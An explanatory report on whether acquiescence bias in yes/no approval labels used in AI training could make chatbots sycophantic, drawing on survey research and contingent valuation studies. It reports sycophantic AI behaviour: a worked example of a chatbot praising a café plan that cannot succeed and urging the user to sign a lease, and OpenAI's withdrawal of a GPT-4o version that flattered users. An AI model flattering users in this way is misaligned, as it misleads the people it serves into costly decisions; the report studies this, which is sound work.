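# Acquiescence bias in yes/no feedback and sycophancy in AI models

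## What are approval labels, and what is acquiescence?

Acquiescence bias, also known as yea-saying, is the tendency of survey respondents to answer yes, true or agree whatever the question says. AI developers also collect yes/no judgments and use them in training. Users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer, paid raters mark answers as acceptable, and some models grade other models' answers as correct or incorrect. If these judgments lean towards yes for reasons unrelated to the answers, training may pass that bias on to the model. One suspected outcome is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment.

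An approval label is a yes/no verdict on a single AI answer. For example, suppose a user wants to open a café in a village of 400 people, and her business plan needs 200 paying customers a day to cover the rent. She asks a chatbot for its opinion, and it calls the plan exciting and well thought out and suggests that she sign the lease soon. She presses thumbs-up, and that click is an approval label.

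### From the click to the model

Developers want such clicks because many requests have no answer key. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots. Nobody can look up which poem is better the way they could look up a president's name. Advice about a café is a mixed case. The village's population of 400 is a fact, but whether the advice is good is a judgment, so the developer relies on what people say they like.

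*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta collected reactions from users of its chatbot and trained a model on them. Users can press and hold an answer to add a heart. An answer with a heart is labelled 1 and an answer without one is labelled 0, so an answer the user didn't react to gets the same label as one they disliked. The team gathered a million examples, each containing the recent conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's answer and the label. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the team raised the share of answers with hearts to 10% of the training data.

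On these examples the team trained a reward model, which is a model that learns from human judgments to score answers. This one predicts the probability p that an answer will receive a heart. With ℓ for the label, training makes the following penalty as small as possible:

L = −[ℓ log p + (1 − ℓ) log(1 − p)]

Across many similar answers, the penalty is smallest when p equals the share labeled 1. The score therefore estimates how often people click. It doesn't separately estimate how good the answer was, and it can't distinguish a considered click from an automatic one.

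The last step is to train the chatbot towards higher scores. In Meta's experiment, the chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the team updated the chatbot on the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines the same process for ChatGPT, in which the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely. One click on the café answer changes almost nothing, but if people with weak plans reliably click to approve encouraging answers, those answers score well and the chatbot becomes more likely to encourage the next person with a weak plan.

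A pairwise comparison works differently. The rater sees two answers, say the flattering one about the café and a blunt one that points out how few people live in the village, and picks the better. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the scores r of answers A and B give the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

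A's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores, so it is 73% whether A and B score 2 and 1 or 12 and 11. The rater also picks between answers instead of saying yes or no, so a habit of saying yes can't affect the choice, though a habit of picking the first answer still could.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) calls the verdict on a single answer "critique". It notes that this kind of judgment has no fixed reference point, so the rater has to keep a consistent standard from one item to the next. In a comparison, the other answer provides the reference point. Our café owner has to decide whether an answer is good without being told what to compare it with, which leaves more room for habit to affect the verdict.

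Developers often use both yes/no judgments and comparisons. Han and colleagues trained a second reward model, for helpfulness, on comparisons by expert annotators. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mix behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A model trained on comparisons supplied the main reward, while smaller yes/no classifiers predicted what a user would do next. The team ended up using two of these classifiers to help choose training examples. One predicted whether the user would give a thumbs-up, and the other whether the user would continue the conversation. The team limited the classifiers to this role because user data stayed noisy even after heavy filtering.

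A language model can also take the rater's place. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes giving a model instructions on how to judge, the user's prompt and two answers, then asking for a verdict. Such a model is an AI grader. When it judges a single answer "correct" or "incorrect", its verdict is an approval label, just like the café owner's click.

### Why someone might press thumbs-up

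Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, defines yea-saying as "agreeing regardless of what is asked" and found that 7% of respondents in one online sample said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions. The standard way to detect yea-saying is to reverse a question's wording so that a yes has the opposite meaning. In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023), Hill and Roberts asked some people whether it was true that Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump and others whether it was true that he did not. They assigned the wordings at random, so the two groups should hold the same beliefs on average. If the shares saying yes to the two wordings add up to more than 100%, some people are saying yes regardless of the wording.

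The same method separates several possible reasons for the café owner's click. We could ask her whether the flattering answer is good, whether it is bad, and whether the blunt answer is good.

| Reason for approving | Is the flattering answer good? | Is the flattering answer bad? | Is the blunt answer good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leniency | Yes | No | Yes |
| Liking to be agreed with | Yes | No | No |
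| Social desirability | Yes | No | Yes |

Leniency is a low standard for approval. A lenient user approves an answer because it is polite and on topic. Someone who likes to be agreed with may have a high standard, but the wrong one. She approves because she wants the café and the answer takes her side. Social desirability is the tendency to give whatever reply makes a good impression. She may feel that a thumbs-down is rude, or a paid rater may suspect that the company hopes for approval. On these three questions, social desirability looks just like leniency. To tell them apart, researchers can check whether the approval fades when the rater believes nobody is watching.

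Satisficing means giving an answer that is good enough to finish the task instead of working out the best one. It has no row in the table because it is a way of working, not a fixed pattern of answers. A rater with 200 items left in the queue may approve the café answer without comparing the number of customers with the number of villagers. Plieninger and Heck (2018), in *A New Model for Acquiescence*, report that satisficing theory treats acquiescence as one result of such shortcuts. But a tired rater could just as well reject everything or always take the first option on the screen. Plieninger and Heck also warn that careless people who miss a negation can inflate the count of yeses without leaning towards yes. For example, a rater who reads "bad" as "good" will accidentally produce the pattern in the top row of the table.

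Sycophancy is a property of the model. The café answer was flattering before anyone rated it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and urged impulsive actions. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training rewards. The timing makes approval labels an obvious possible cause, but it doesn't show which of the motives in the table led users to give those ratings.

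### A formula for the automatic yes

Plieninger and Heck model each reply as the end of a branching path. With some probability the person takes a branch that ends in agreement whatever the item says. Otherwise the person weighs the content and agrees or disagrees accordingly. Their full version handles five-point scales and needs extra branches for middling and extreme replies. For a plain yes/no question it shrinks to one line:

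P = s + (1 − s)q

The developer observes an approval rate, P. The automatic-yes share, s, is the fraction of judgments in which the person says yes regardless of content. The true approval rate, q, is the fraction of judgments that would be yes if everyone answered based on content alone.

Suppose 100 users see the café answer, with s = 0.2 and q = 0.7. Twenty approve automatically, and 70% of the other 80 approve on content, which makes 56, so the developer sees 76% approval. If the developer asks the same users whether the answer is bad, the same 20 say yes, and so do the 24 who disliked it, for a total of 44%. The two figures add up to 120%, which could not happen if everyone answered on content.

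The inflation, P − q, equals s(1 − q), which is six points in this example. For an answer that only 10% of people would approve on content, the observed rate is 28%, an inflation of eighteen points. Automatic yeses therefore raise approval of bad answers more than approval of good ones. Hill and Roberts make the equivalent point that, in surveys, rarer beliefs have a larger share of apparent believers who say yes by default.

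They also show why a single percentage can't separate belief from acquiescence. Suppose 30% of respondents say "True" when asked whether Barack Obama's health care reform created "death panels". It could be that 30% believe it, or that nobody does and 30% defaulted to "True". In the formula, s = 0 with q = 0.3, s = 0.3 with q = 0, and s = 0.2 with q = 0.125 all give 30%. A developer looking at 76% approval for the café answer has the same problem of one equation with two unknowns.

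People who approve because their standards are low, or because the answer agrees with them, are responding to content, so they count towards q. This means q doesn't measure quality. Even a perfect correction for acquiescence would leave all of these approvals in place, and the café answer could still score well.

The formula also assumes that acquiescence is an automatic yes, which is disputed. In the rival account, which psychologists call a shift model, each person has a constant tendency to agree that is added to their actual opinion. A strong enough opinion can outweigh this tendency, but it can't outweigh an automatic yes. (Leniency is also a shift, but in the standard for a good answer, so it produces a "no" when the question is whether the answer is bad.) The shift model implies that yes-saying and no-saying are two ends of one scale, so the two habits should have a strong negative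 correlation. Plieninger and Heck cite two earlier studies that found correlations of 0.28 and −0.16, but they don't rule out the model. The value s = 0.2 is only a round number for arithmetic; in their simulations, they gave the average person a 5% chance of agreeing automatically.

### The hypothesis

The idea that acquiescence in approval labels makes models sycophantic is a chain of three claims, and it fails if any one of them does:

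1. Raters say yes too readily when they judge AI answers.
2. They do so more for agreeable answers than for blunt ones.
3. Training turns that difference into behaviour.

Survey findings don't establish that raters say yes too readily, because a click is not always an answer to a question. Meta's users chose to attach hearts to one message in a thousand, and a tendency to say yes to any question has no effect when nobody asks one. A paid rater who must answer "Is this response acceptable?" hundreds of times is much more like a survey respondent, who is also expected to answer each question.

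Even if an automatic yes ignores an answer's content, that content may affect how often people say yes automatically. A pleasant answer gives the café owner little reason to stop and think, while a blunt one might. Plieninger and Heck's model allows for this by letting some items draw more automatic agreement than others. Some survey evidence also supports this. For widely covered fake news headlines, Hill and Roberts found that the gap between the two wordings was about 7 points wider when the headline suited the respondent's politics.

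The difference in bias between two answers matters more than how large the bias is overall. Suppose half of all users would approve either café answer on content, so q = 0.5 for both. If s is 0.3 for the flattering answer and 0.1 for the blunt one, the observed approval rates are 65% and 55%, and the flattering answer leads by ten points entirely because of the difference in s. If s is 0.2 for both, each gets 60%.

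Even a real ten-point lead may not last through training, because approval labels are seldom the only signal. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts. A small bias in one signal could vanish in a mix like that, but it could also grow, because training keeps pushing the model towards whatever raises the total score, and flattery is easy to produce.

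## How strong is the tendency to say yes in surveys, and what causes it?

Most estimates of the automatic-yes share in surveys fall between 5% and 15%. The share depends a good deal on who is answering, and some apparent acquiescence comes from people who click through paid surveys without trying to answer them.

### Asking the same question both ways

Hill and Roberts wrote reversed versions of 53 statements, many of them from other researchers' surveys. They randomly chose which version to show separately for each person and question, so each respondent saw a mixture. They then recoded the answers so that both versions measured the same belief. For example, answering "false" to the statement that the Pope did not endorse Trump counted as believing that he did, as did answering "true" to the original. "Not sure" counted as not believing under both wordings.

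The last step is to subtract apparent belief under the reversed wording from apparent belief under the original wording. People who answer on content cancel out, because they count the same way under both wordings. An automatic yes counts as belief under the original wording and as disbelief under the reversed one, so the gap equals s, the share of people who say yes automatically. In the café example, 76% say yes when asked if the answer is good, and 44% say yes when asked if it is bad, which leaves 56% who seem to think it good on the second question. The gap is 20 percentage points, which matches the example's s of 0.2.

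Hill and Roberts ran six surveys in the United States and China, and the original wording produced more apparent belief than the reversed wording for 52 of the 53 statements. Under the original wording, 64% seemed to believe that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new emails on Hillary Clinton's server, compared with 22% under the reversed wording. Similarly, 24% seemed to accept a little violence to get votes counted correctly under the original wording, compared with 12% under the reversed one. Some gaps were close to zero, and for the claim that the government planned the 9/11 attacks, the reversed wording produced 12.5 points more apparent belief. Offering money for correct answers didn't solve the problem.

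The two versions of a question may not always be exact opposites. For instance, 80% agreed that presidential candidates should accept a narrow defeat, while only 52% disagreed that they "need not" accept one, but a careful reader might not treat those statements as opposites. Hill and Roberts therefore looked separately at 35 questions where the reversal only added or removed a "not". The average bias on these was slightly larger, at 8.9 points compared with 7.3 for the looser reversals.

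People often misjudge statements containing the word "not". *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer, 2005) cites an old experiment in which people misjudged 35% of statements such as "6 is not an even number", but only 2% of those without a "not". Suppose 20% of people believe a rumour, nobody acquiesces, and one reader in ten misses the "not". The reversed wording then puts belief at 26%, which makes the gap minus six points. If 80% believe the rumour, the same mistakes produce a gap of plus six. Misreading therefore makes acquiescence look weaker for minority beliefs and stronger for majority ones. Researchers can avoid the problem by reversing a statement without using "not". In one pair that Saris and colleagues describe, one group judges whether individuals are more to blame for crime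 than social conditions, and the other judges whether social conditions are more to blame than individuals.

### Fourteen respondents with an education level of −3105

Hill and Roberts originally reported that less educated people acquiesced more, which fitted decades of earlier research. But Bouyamourn, Cruz and Ornstein found that the survey company had entered −3105 as the education level of 14 of the 2,055 respondents in the December 2020 survey. Education was otherwise coded on an eight-step scale, which the regression treated as numeric, so these 14 extreme values almost entirely determined the slope.

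Hill and Roberts published a correction in January 2025. Without the 14 erroneous values, the slope changed sign, and more educated respondents now appeared to acquiesce more. The main findings did not change. Hill and Roberts added that education coefficients with five significant digits should have caught their attention.

In the original survey, people with postgraduate degrees were the readiest to say yes, and *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* describes an August 2025 replication designed to find out why. The researchers put the questions to 2,193 people on Lucid, the marketplace that had supplied the original sample, and to 3,036 people on Bovitz–Forthright, a panel with a better record of response quality. The average gap was about 15 points in the original survey, 12 in the new Lucid sample and 5 on Bovitz–Forthright. Each step of education added 2.2 points to the gap in the original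 data and 1.2 in the new Lucid sample, but the link with education disappeared on Bovitz–Forthright.

The team considered three explanations. Educated people might half-remember a news story and defer to the researchers on the details. They might also be reluctant to choose "not sure", which would leave more of them answering yes. Or some might not be educated people, but respondents who claim a rare qualification and click through. To test the first explanation, the replication included a recent, very widely reported rumour that officials in Springfield, Ohio, had credible reports of people eating pets. Well-informed respondents should have been able to judge this for themselves, yet the gap among self-described postgraduates on Lucid was still nearly 25 points. The better panel showed no significant gap at any level of education. The second explanation also failed, because the education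 link was absent on the better panel whether or not respondents could choose "not sure".

That leaves respondents who misreport their education. Few people have a postgraduate degree, so even a modest number of people who falsely claim one can make up a large part of that group. On Bovitz–Forthright, the team could check claimed degrees against the company's records. A weak link with education remained even among Lucid respondents who passed all the attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading.

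If the two panels differ mainly in how seriously people answer, more than half of the 12-point gap on Lucid comes from respondents who don't answer seriously. This is a rough inference, since the panels may differ in other ways.

### People who have been to the Space Station

Mercer studied the same kind of respondent more directly, using a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 American adults. They also came through the Lucid marketplace, an "opt-in" source where people sign up themselves and collect a small reward for each survey. Four trap questions asked about things that almost nobody could truthfully claim. Ten percent of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 8% said they had served on a class of icebreaker that had only two ships. Nine percent said they had received payments from a government railway agency that closed in 1920, and 6% said they used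 Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had made up. In all, 18% made at least one of these claims.

Mercer then compared three ways of removing such people. The simplest was to drop anyone who said yes to a trap. The second was a commercial system that tests people before the survey starts, with a few short questions and checks on their device and location. For the third, Pew asked respondents for their name and address and kept only those it could find in a national file of registered voters. The table shows how many respondents each method removed and how the rest behaved. The order effect in the last column is the average advantage, over 13 questions, that an answer gained from appearing first instead of last.

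| Screening | Respondents removed | Yes to at least 10 of 15 questions, all adults | Same, ages 18–29 | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 10% | 7 points |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 2% or less | 3 points |
| Commercial prescreening | 48% | 2% | 4% | 4 points |
| Voter file | 64% | 12% | 25% | 9 points |

The trap questions seem to work very well, but some of that success comes from their design, since they catch people by their false yeses and so remove those who say yes a lot. The drop in the order effect is better evidence, because that effect doesn't involve saying yes or no and still fell by more than half.

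Matching against the voter file made things worse because it mostly removed honest people. About half the sample declined to give a name and address, and only 3% of those who declined said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Agreeing to give an address is itself a way of saying yes. A fair number of bogus respondents also gave details that matched a real voter, possibly someone else.

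Politeness alone doesn't seem to explain these respondents' answers. Those who said yes ten or more times reported voting for Donald Trump over Kamala Harris by 30 points. In an earlier Pew study that asked about the 2020 election, similar respondents favoured Joe Biden by 34 to 51 points. Mercer suggests that many of them name whoever won.

Extreme yea-sayers are also rare in surveys that recruit participants at random. In Pew's 2023 comparison, 8% of opt-in respondents said yes to at least 10 of 16 questions, against 1% to 2% in randomly recruited panels. But that count only captures extreme cases. A person who has three truthful yeses to give in a set of 15 questions, and automatically says yes to a tenth of the rest, would reach ten yeses less than once in ten thousand surveys. A panel with almost no extreme yea-sayers can therefore still have a mild bias spread across many people, like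 the 5 points on Bovitz–Forthright.

### Why honest respondents say yes

Acquiescence is much older than online panels, so fraud can't be the whole explanation. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, reviewed the earlier experiments. Across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, while 42% disagreed with its opposite. Across seven studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, and 10% disagreed with both. Krosnick estimated the average effect at about 10% and reported comparable evidence for true/false and yes/no questions. In one demonstration, researchers gave people no questions and asked them to guess which answers an experimenter was imagining. People guessed "agree" much more often than "disagree".

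Sociologists have tended to explain acquiescence by deference. A respondent who sees the interviewer as having higher status may go along with whatever the interviewer appears to believe. The evidence is mixed. Krosnick found about as many studies in which people of low status didn't acquiesce more as studies in which they did. Telephone interviews also drew more acquiescence than interviews in person, the opposite of what we would expect if the presence of a higher-status stranger caused it. Social pressure still seems to matter in some settings. *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*, by Conrad, Davis and colleagues, examines interviews that test draft questionnaires. The interviewer repeatedly asks whether anything was unclear, and people may respond by reporting problems they never had.

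Psychologists have more often treated acquiescence as a personal style, in which generally agreeable people also tend to agree in questionnaires. The tendency is fairly stable over short periods. According to Krosnick, a person's acquiescence correlates about 0.75 with their acquiescence a month later and 0.67 after four months. After four years the correlation falls to 0.35, which is low for a personality trait. The tendency also carries over poorly from one topic to another. On a single occasion, acquiescence on one set of yes/no questions correlated only 0.16 with acquiescence on another set, compared with 0.34 for agree/disagree questions. People also acquiesce to a more similar degree on questions that are close together in a questionnaire than on questions far apart, so some of the tendency looks more like a passing mood.

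*Who's a yea-sayer?* (Posten and Steinmetz, 2022) offers more recent support for the idea that agreeing is a personal style. Posten and Steinmetz suspected that people who habitually trust others would also agree more, partly because they want to get along and partly because they look first for information that fits what they have just heard. In World Values Survey data on about 76,500 people in 51 countries, trust correlated 0.248 with average agreement across 144 questions on varied subjects, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation between people. Posten and Steinmetz concede that trusting people might also really hold more of the views in question. In their later experiments, which partly avoid this problem by moving away from opinions, more trusting people were also more willing to approve money for others and to keep a suggested default when making a real choice.

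Krosnick's own explanation is satisficing, which has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a person thinks about the statement but starts by looking for reasons to agree, as people usually do when they test an idea, and gets tired before looking for reasons to disagree. In the strong form, the person doesn't evaluate the statement at all and picks "agree" because it is easy and polite. Both forms should be more common when the task is hard or the person is less able or less motivated to do it.

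Most of the evidence Krosnick reviewed fits the idea that agreeing takes less effort than disagreeing. Acquiescence increases when questions are difficult, when people are tired and when researchers encourage guessing, and it is more common among people who have weaker cognitive skills or don't enjoy thinking. *Uncovering the role of foreign language on acquiescence* describes a test by Knowles and Condon (1999), who showed people pairs of opposite traits, such as "extroverted" and "introverted", one word at a time, and asked whether each word described them. A consistent person would accept half the words. People accepted more words when they had a second mental task, and they were slower to reject a word than to accept one. Knowles and Condon concluded that understanding a statement involves briefly accepting it, and that rejecting it takes extra effort.

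Krosnick reports that acquiescence is no more common among people who care little about the topic or are unsure of their opinion. If it came from lack of effort, it should be more common among them.

Careless responding is hard to separate from satisficing, because a careless person may be doing strong satisficing from the first question to the last. According to *Understanding Acquiescence Bias* (2026), careless people who say yes a lot fail fewer attention checks, so their carelessness is harder to detect. This may partly explain why attention checks did so little for the Lucid sample.

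Among people answering in good faith, the best-supported cause of yes-saying is satisficing, or giving an acceptable answer to save effort. In cheap online samples, bogus respondents are probably the main cause. These causes would also produce different patterns in approval labels. If raters are saving effort, their approval rates should rise towards the end of a long queue and on answers that are hard to check. If the cause is personal style, the same raters would approve too much from the first item onwards, and a developer could identify them.

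### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

Some researchers have looked for acquiescence and found little. Sadurska (2021), in *Do people have a tendency to agree on anonymous surveys administered online?*, gave a personality test to 703 Americans, half of whom saw the answer options in reverse order. People leaned slightly towards agreeing, with an average reply of 0.34 on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). Part of that lean came from flattering statements. Each step from an undesirable trait to a neutral one, or from neutral to desirable, raised agreement by 0.9. After Sadurska adjusted for this, the remaining tendency to agree was 0.2, about 3% of the length of the scale. Putting "agree" first made almost no difference, which Sadurska took as a sign that people weren't satisficing (settling for the first acceptable answer).

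That last step is doubtful. Changing the order of the options only tests whether people take the first acceptable answer. People who agree to save effort will do so wherever "agree" appears. The questions were also about the respondents, and most people don't need to think hard about whether they tell lies. From Krosnick's evidence, we would expect little acquiescence on such easy questions. Still, the result is a useful warning that many yeses can come from people who want to look good or who really are fairly honest and kind.

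A second reason for caution is an experiment in which the format that drew more yeses was probably the better one. In Pew Research Center's *When Online Survey Respondents Only ‘Select Some That Apply’* (2019), 4,581 adults answered questions about unpleasant events, such as losing a job and struggling to find another. Half ticked whatever applied on a list, and the other half answered yes or no to each event. All twelve events were reported more often in the yes/no format, by an average of 8 percentage points. For example, 52% said yes when asked if a mechanic or home repairman had overcharged them, while 36% ticked that event on the list.

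Acquiescence would produce this pattern, but so would people skimming the list and leaving boxes empty. Pew assumed that people are more likely to hide an addiction or a bankruptcy than to invent one, and so concluded that the higher yes/no figures were more accurate. Nobody checked the answers against records. The survey's design also kept acquiescence low. Pew recruits this panel at random, and the options read "Yes, has happened to me" and "No, has not happened to me", which are more specific than a plain yes or no and so reduce acquiescence.

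An earlier Pew experiment with vaguer questions had a more worrying result. When people had to say yes or no to whether "honor and duty are my core values" described them well, 78% said yes, compared with 44% who chose it from a tick list. Pew could not explain the 34-point difference, but noted that answers about vague attitudes are generally more sensitive to question format than answers about concrete events. Asking whether an AI answer is "good" is closer to asking about a vague attitude than about a concrete event.

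Developers collect approval in both the tick-list and yes/no formats. Meta's optional hearts work like a tick list and probably miss a lot of real approval. A paid rater who must judge every answer is using the yes/no format, which leaves more room for automatic approval.

### Acquiescence and correlations

Acquiescence can distort correlations as well as averages, which matters because a reward model learns which features of an answer go together with approval. Suppose 10% of people hold one unusual belief, 10% hold another, and the two beliefs are unrelated. If 20% of respondents say yes to everything and the rest answer truthfully, each question gets 28% yeses, about 21% of people say yes to both, and the correlation between the two answers is 0.64 instead of zero. Acquiescence can also reverse the sign of a correlation. If nobody holds both beliefs, the true correlation is −0.11, but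 the survey would show 0.60.

This happens because the same people supply all the automatic yeses. If everyone instead said yes automatically to a random fifth of the questions, each question would still get 28%, but two unrelated beliefs would stay uncorrelated, and the correlation of −0.11 would only shrink to −0.03. A small group of bogus respondents can therefore greatly distort a correlation, even though the average doesn't depend on who acquiesces.

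Acquiescence also distorts comparisons between groups when one group acquiesces more than another. *The American Voter* (1960) showed that less educated people had scored as more authoritarian on a questionnaire because they agreed more. The questionnaire had counted every "agree" as a sign of authoritarianism. Hill and Roberts found a milder distortion in their own data. The link between people's politics and their belief in widely covered fake headlines was 45% weaker under the reversed wording.

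*Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) examines acquiescence in agree/disagree scales that political scientists use to measure traits such as populism, racism and sexism. A measure has criterion validity if it is related to other things as it should be. Across 160 tests, acquiescence could severely distort the strength of these relationships and even reverse their direction. The size of the bias varied between samples and traits, so a correction from one survey may not suit another. The estimated relationships also depended on whether researchers balanced the question wording and on which statistical model they used.

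## What did surveys that ask people to vote on a price find about yea-saying?

To estimate what an unspoiled coastline is worth to the public, economists describe a project that would protect it, tell each person what it would cost them, and ask for a yes or no. This question resembles an approval label because the respondent judges one proposal with nothing to compare it with. Each automatic yes raises the estimated value, and these surveys usually produce higher values than surveys in which people name their own amount. Yea-saying probably explains part of the difference, but other motives also lead people to accept a price they wouldn't pay.

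### Why economists ask people to vote

When an oil spill kills fish, a court can work out the fishermen's losses from the missing catch and the market price. It has no such evidence for people who never visit the coast but are glad it exists, because they don't buy anything that would show how much they value it. Contingent valuation uses surveys to ask them directly. It aims to measure willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to get something.

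The method became fiercely disputed after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska. Bateman, Langford and colleagues recount in *Elicitation and truncation effects in contingent valuation studies* (1995) that researchers used it to estimate the public's loss, and that Exxon commissioned studies and held a seminar that heavily criticised it. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write the US rules for oil spill damages, then asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow for advice.

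Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, gave contingent valuation cautious approval and preferred a vote on a stated price to an open-ended question such as "What is the largest amount you would be willing to pay?" People sometimes vote on local taxes, but they rarely have to price a public good themselves. An open-ended question also lets them make a point by naming a huge sum they won't have to pay. In a vote, someone who values a project at $60 does best by accepting a price of $50 and refusing $100.

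Carson and Groves (2011), in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, explain when this argument works. Respondents must believe that their answers might influence a decision they care about. How they would pay also matters. If the project depends on donations, a yes may help bring it about without committing the person to donate, so even a thoughtful respondent has a reason to exaggerate. A compulsory tax removes that reason.

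However, an incentive to answer truthfully only affects people who think about the price, so it doesn't prevent automatic yeses. The panel did see a related risk that someone unwilling to pay might say yes because they think the interviewer hopes for it. It still usually preferred face-to-face interviews, but wanted major studies to run experiments on the interviewers' influence.

### From yes shares to dollars

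A single vote shows only whether a person would pay one particular price, so researchers randomly assign different prices to different people. Suppose a survey about restoring a wetland uses prices of $10, $50, $100 and $200, and the shares of people who would really pay them are 80%, 50%, 20% and 0%. Since 80% would pay $10 but only 50% would pay $50, the project must be worth between $10 and $50 to 30% of people.

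Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, describe a cautious way to turn these shares into an average, known as the Turnbull estimator. It credits each person with the lowest amount that fits the votes. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the prices from lowest to highest, and P₁, P₂ and so on are the yes shares, then:

lower-bound mean = Σ Aⱼ(Pⱼ − Pⱼ₊₁)

The yes share above the highest price counts as zero. For the wetland, the sum is $10 × 0.3 + $50 × 0.3 + $100 × 0.2, or $38.

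Now suppose 20% of people say yes automatically. With s = 0.2, the formula P = s + (1 − s)q turns the yes shares into 84%, 60%, 36% and 20%. The lower-bound mean becomes 10 × 0.24 + 50 × 0.24 + 100 × 0.16 + 200 × 0.2, or $70.40. More than half of that comes from the 20% who accept $200, a price nobody in this example would really pay.

If s is the same at every price, the calculation simplifies to:

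observed mean = (1 − s) × true mean + s × highest price

The error is therefore s × (highest price − true mean). It grows with the highest price, which the researchers choose. In the table, the population and the lower prices stay the same, and only the endpoint of the price list changes.

| Highest price in the survey | Mean without automatic yeses | Mean with s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $38 | $50.40 |
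| $200 | $38 | $70.40 |
| $400 | $38 | $110.40 |
| $1,000 | $38 | $230.40 |

Yea-saying distorts the median less than the mean. Automatic yeses raise the median from $50 to about $71, but adding higher prices to the list doesn't raise it further. Economists need the mean to calculate a total, though, because they multiply it by the number of households. With the 100 million American households at the time of the panel, the extra $32.40 in the wetland example would add more than $3 billion.

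### Comparing votes with stated amounts

The usual test for yea-saying compares votes with amounts that people name themselves. If everyone answers based on the content of the question, the share who accept $100 in a vote should equal the share who name $100 or more. Bateman and colleagues reviewed earlier comparisons of this kind. One showed no significant difference, most of the others showed higher averages for the yes/no format, and none showed lower ones. The OECD's *Contingent valuation method*, a later guide to the field, reports that a growing number of such results gradually made economists less enthusiastic about yes/no questions.

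In *Differences between Continuous and Discrete Contingent Value Estimates*, Ready, Buzby and Hu (1996) asked people to value improvements in food safety. Part of the sample answered yes or no to a price, and the rest gave an amount on a continuous scale. The yes/no format consistently led to much larger estimates. Most or all of the difference came from how people answered rather than from the statistical methods. Ready and colleagues suggest that yea-saying is part of the explanation.

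They also found that people who gave amounts offered more for larger improvements, while the yes/no answers showed no significant effect of size. Automatic yeses would weaken such an effect, but they wouldn't remove it unless they were very common. If a larger improvement raises the true yes share from 50% to 60%, the observed share still rises from 60% to 68% when s = 0.2. Either s was well above 0.2 in this survey, or something else hid the effect, possibly the yes/no format itself. A yes or no carries less information than an amount, so real differences are harder to detect.

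In *An independent sample test of yea-saying and starting point bias* (1995), Holmes and Kramer compared yes/no questions with a payment card, on which people pick one of many listed amounts, using a separate group for each format. Someone who would pick $30 on the card should refuse to pay $50 in a vote, so the card answers can be used to predict the votes. Holmes and Kramer compared actual answers with simulated ones and found that both the average and the spread of willingness to pay depended on the format. A further test indicated that both yea-saying and the stated price had influenced the votes.

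Yeung, Smith and colleagues (2006), in *Empirical implications of response acquiescence in discrete-choice contingent valuation*, asked physicians to accept or refuse a price for computerising their clinics, then asked the same physicians an open-ended question about its value. A doctor who accepts a price and then names a lower maximum has contradicted the first answer, which is more direct evidence of yea-saying than a difference between two groups. Yeung and colleagues concluded that yea-saying was a problem even in this highly educated sample.

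They also found that the usual statistical analysis could make the bias worse. Many researchers fit a smooth curve to the yes shares instead of using the lower bound. The curve continues past the highest price, so the estimate can assign people who accepted that price an even higher value. How much this magnifies the bias depends on the curve the researcher assumes.

The gap between formats could therefore come from the analysis alone. In *Bias in Discrete Response Contingent Valuation*, Kanninen (1995) investigated why seemingly harmless changes to a statistical model can produce very different estimates of willingness to pay. She tested explanations including the choice of prices, the sample size and outliers. In yes/no data, an outlier is an answer that is very unlikely under the model, such as a yes at an extremely high price, so a few automatic yeses could greatly distort the estimates.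 *Referendum contingent valuation estimates* adds that chance differences in who receives which price can also shift the result.

Huang and Smith argued that errors in the statistical model could explain the gap between yes/no and open-ended answers. In *Does Specification Error Explain the Discrepancy*, Poe and Vossler (2001) challenged some of the tests behind that argument. Their criticism and the finding on food safety make it unlikely that such errors explain the whole gap. People probably do answer the two kinds of question differently, but not necessarily because of yea-saying.

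### When the stated amounts are too low

If the amounts people name are accurate, we can calculate the automatic-yes share, s, at any price. Let q be the share who name at least that price and P the share who vote yes at that price. Rearranging the formula gives s = (P − q)/(1 − q). At $100 in the wetland example, s is (0.36 − 0.20)/0.80, or 0.2.

People asked an open-ended question may name less than they would pay, and Bateman and colleagues give several reasons. Someone who thinks the project will happen anyway can claim little interest to keep their own bill down. Someone who expects everyone to share the cost equally may name that share, even if the project is worth more to them. And people who have never had to price a wetland may be cautious. Such underbidding would explain some of the gap between open-ended answers and the higher values from votes. The NOAA panel had worried about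 the opposite, that people would exaggerate, which would make the higher values from votes even more suspicious.

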